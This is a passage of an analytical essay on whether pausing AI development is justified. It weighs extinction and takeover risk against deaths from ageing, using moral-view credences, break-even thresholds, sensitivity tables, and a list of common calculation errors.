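The objection is stronger if progress comes in steps. Each new generation of AI might need its own dangerous launch and might bring only part of the cure for ageing. Ten launches, each with a 1% risk of extinction, carry a combined risk of 9.6%, and a developer who judged them one at a time might never consider the combined risk.

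The two moral views also differ greatly on an endless series of such gambles. Suppose AI brought a permanent 1% yearly risk of extinction, but AI medicine cut the yearly risk of death from all other causes to 1 in 1,400. People alive now would have about 93 years left on average, about twice the 45 they have today. This could be a good outcome on a person-affecting view but a disaster on the total view, because humanity would last only another century on average.

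A flat rate also ignores how high the risk is to begin with, a problem separate from the argument about repetition. Suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of killing everyone and a year's work would lower that to 89.1%. The rule favours launching, because the year removes less than 1 point of risk. But only a tenth of the people who die during the year would have survived a launch today, so those deaths lower the average chance of survival for people alive now by about 0.07 points. That is far less than the 0.9 points gained, so waiting is better for them.

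People may also care about the level of risk itself. Greenblatt guesses that an ordinary person who counts only existing people would delay indefinitely if a launch were expected to kill more than 5–20% of humanity, even if waiting made it no safer. In Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching, a risk of up to 97% is acceptable, and no yearly rate can represent the difference between these limits.

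### What ordinary preferences imply

Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett also disagree about which rate fits common sense. Greenblatt suggests 0.1 points, because most people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity continuing for at least a few generations, than about defeating ageing. Barnett thinks 1 point is closer. He points out that individuals spend heavily on healthcare and societies on medical research, while work on existential risk gets very little. He adds that governments run up large debts, households save little and birth rates are falling.

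Greenblatt answers that spending patterns also suggest little concern about ageing, since research aimed directly at it gets even less money than preventing catastrophes does. He proposes taking the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halving it to allow for people's greater concern for children, which gives roughly 0.1 points. Barnett replies that much ordinary medicine is in effect anti-ageing work. Campaigns against smoking, for example, prevent the gradual damage that makes people old and ill. He expects people to pay a lot for treatments proven to slow ageing. Greenblatt partly accepts this, but still thinks people would say that the death of a child or young adult matters five to ten times as much as losing the chance to live to 130.

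In the forum discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom makes a similar argument about governments. He thinks concern for current citizens describes their behaviour less badly than neutral concern for everyone who might ever live, because they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive now. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

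That reply seems right, and it weakens most of the evidence on Barnett's side. A couple who decide against a third child are weighing the costs of raising one, not whether there should be people in 2200. Low spending on extinction risk may reflect disbelief in the danger. Low saving is ambiguous for another reason. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who are impatient both because they may die and because humanity may end. Parents can partly hedge against their own death through their children, but not against extinction. Someone who takes the danger seriously therefore has a reason to spend now, even if they care a lot about the future.

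Healthcare spending is better evidence that people value their own survival, but it doesn't distinguish well between rates of 0.1 and 1. If d is 0.7%, full concern for two further generations the size of the present one gives a rate of 0.23 points, and full concern for six gives 0.1. Many people care about their descendants over the next century or two, and that concern leads to a rate in this range without any commitment to the total view.

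Attitudes to risk complicate the comparison. One of Grace's readers imagines injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of extending her natural lifespan to 200. Her life expectancy would rise a lot, but almost any parent would be horrified, partly because nobody asked them. Many parents would refuse even if asked, which suggests that judging by average life expectancy overstates how much risk people want. Another reader compares the case to early smallpox inoculation, which some parents chose even though it could kill. Refusing inoculation was also dangerous, because the child faced a deadly disease without it.

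These arguments are about which rate is reasonable, but in many cases every rate leads to the same decision. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause could cut takeover risk by a third or a half. If the risk starts at 10%, that is a reduction of at least 1.7 percentage points per year of pause, which satisfies even the 1-point rule. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4% and doubts that a year's pause would reduce it meaningfully. At that estimate, a one-year pause would have to remove a quarter of the risk to meet the same rule.

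### Which input matters most

The sensitivity test below starts from d = 0.7%, a risk reduction of Δ = 0.1 points, R = 1,000 and v = 0, where v is the value of an AI-run future relative to a human-run one. These inputs give a break-even credence of 0.6%. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Least favourable to delay | Break-even credence | Most favourable to delay | Break-even credence |
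|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | no credence enough | 6 million | 0.0001% |
| Δ | 0.01 points | 6.9% | 0.5 points | 0.04% |
| v | 0.9 | 6% | 0 | 0.6% |
| d | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.37% | 0.27% |

The values of R range from a world where fertility stays below replacement to one where ten billion people live on Earth for 500 million years. Moving across this range changes the threshold by a factor of two million, even without any space settlement. The range for Δ changes the threshold by a factor of about 170, the range for v by a factor of ten, and the range for d by a factor of three.

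This ranking mostly reflects how uncertain each input is, because near the starting values a 10% error in any of R, Δ or d changes the threshold by roughly 10%.

Two changes would alter the order. Raising v to 0.99 would raise the threshold to 60%, so v matters nearly as much as Δ for someone who expects AI successors to be almost as valuable as humans. When Δ is close to d, small errors in either have a large effect on the threshold. For example, with Δ at 0.6 points, a 10% increase in d raises the threshold by 70%.

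*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* suggests a further discount on R. Its author doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would affect the far future, and compares the problem to experts' disagreement about the effects of housing policy over 20 years. Any benefit might disappear over time. If a delay that prevented a takeover had only a 1% chance of making a lasting difference, an R of 10,000 would work like an R of 100. This objection is fair if AIs will eventually run the world whatever happens, but much weaker if the takeover leaves nothing valuable behind, because extinction is permanent.

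The next table combines a low and a high value of each input to show how much a person's credence matters when all the inputs are uncertain.

| d and Δ | R = 100, v = 0 | R = 100, v = 0.9 | R = 10,000, v = 0 | R = 10,000, v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% and 0.5 points | both favour delay | both favour delay | both favour delay | both favour delay |
| 0.8% and 0.5 points | 0.6% | 6% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
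| 0.4% and 0.05 points | 7% | 70% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 0.8% and 0.05 points | 15% | no credence enough | 0.15% | 1.5% |

Someone with a 1% credence in the total view should delay in 10 of the 16 cases, someone with 10% in 13, and someone with 90% in 15. Raising a credence from 10% to 90% changes the decision in only two cases. Lowering Δ from 0.5 points to 0.05 changes it in three cases for the person at 10% and in four for the person at 1%. The cases are not equally likely, and other values would give different counts, but most people would learn more from a better estimate of Δ than from further reflection on population ethics.

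### Averaging over possible futures

A decision-maker who is unsure about R will get the wrong break-even credence by calculating one for each possible future and averaging the results, and the error can be enormous.

Suppose d is 0.7% and Δ is 0.1 points. There is a 99% chance that R is 10 and a 1% chance that it is 100,000.

1. If R is 10, the break-even credence is 60%.
2. If R is 100,000, it is 0.006%.
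3. The average of these two credences, weighted by probability, is 59.4%.
4. The average value of R is about 1,010, which gives a break-even credence of 0.59%.

The figure in step 4 is the right one because expected moral value averages the stakes across both possible futures, and someone choosing today must decide without knowing which one will occur. A person with 5% credence in the total view should therefore wait, even though there is a 99% chance that the future will be too small to justify waiting. The separate thresholds of 60% and 0.006% would be useful only if that person could find out which future was coming before deciding.

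When Δ is also uncertain, the threshold depends on the average of the product ΔR. Suppose Δ is equally likely to be 0.2 points or zero, and R is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10. Multiplying the average Δ by the average R gives a threshold of 1.2%. But the threshold is 0.6% if the larger R always occurs with the larger Δ, and 60% if it always occurs with a Δ of zero. Large values of Δ and R could plausibly go together, because a world where researchers can learn to control superintelligence may also be one where that system can prevent later disasters.

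In the example with two values of R, the 1% chance of a vast future accounts for 99% of the average stakes. *RileyHarris's Shortform* describes an extreme version of this, which Harris calls "the repugnant solution". In Thorstad's model, an action that could reduce existential risk to zero in every future century would be infinitely valuable. Any nonzero probability of such an outcome then makes the average R infinite and the break-even credence zero.

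Less extreme assumptions can also produce very large stakes, but only in combination. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's work, the danger has to last less than 50 centuries, the risk after that has to stay below 1% per century, and each century has to be more valuable than the one before.

Greenblatt points out that people would not find it strange to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if it paid out more than it took in on average. They also vote and fight in wars, where one person rarely makes the difference. But the chance can be much smaller when someone delays AI for the sake of a vast future. If they have 1% credence in the total view, put the chance of that future at 1%, and expect a year's delay to reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, they are acting on a 1 in 10 million chance, which is 500 times smaller than the chance in the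 lottery.

It therefore helps to calculate the threshold both with and without the vast future, which in this example gives 0.59% and 60%. A person whose credence lies between the two has to decide whether a very small chance of a very large benefit should determine their choice, and a better estimate of d won't help them decide that.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can change a break-even credence by more than any reasonable disagreement about the death rate.

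- Reading odds as credences. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the total view are a credence of 20%, not 25%. The difference is negligible near 1% but large for high thresholds: odds of 3 to 2 are a credence of 60%.
- Mixing yearly and total reductions. If a ten-year pause removes 5 points of risk, the figure to compare it with is the roughly 8% of people who die in ten years, not the 0.7% who die in one.
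- Using the level of risk as the risk reduction. A 10% chance of catastrophe does not mean that a year's delay removes 10 points.
- Counting present deaths twice. R covers later people only, because Δ already includes the people alive now whom extinction would kill. If one further generation of the same size would follow, R is 1. Counting both generations makes it 2 and wrongly halves the threshold.
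- Treating existential risk as extinction risk. MacAskill points out that a 20% existential risk does not imply an 80% chance of survival. If half of humanity survived a takeover and still got the new medicine, someone who cared only about people alive now would need a year's delay to remove 1.4 points of takeover risk instead of 0.7.
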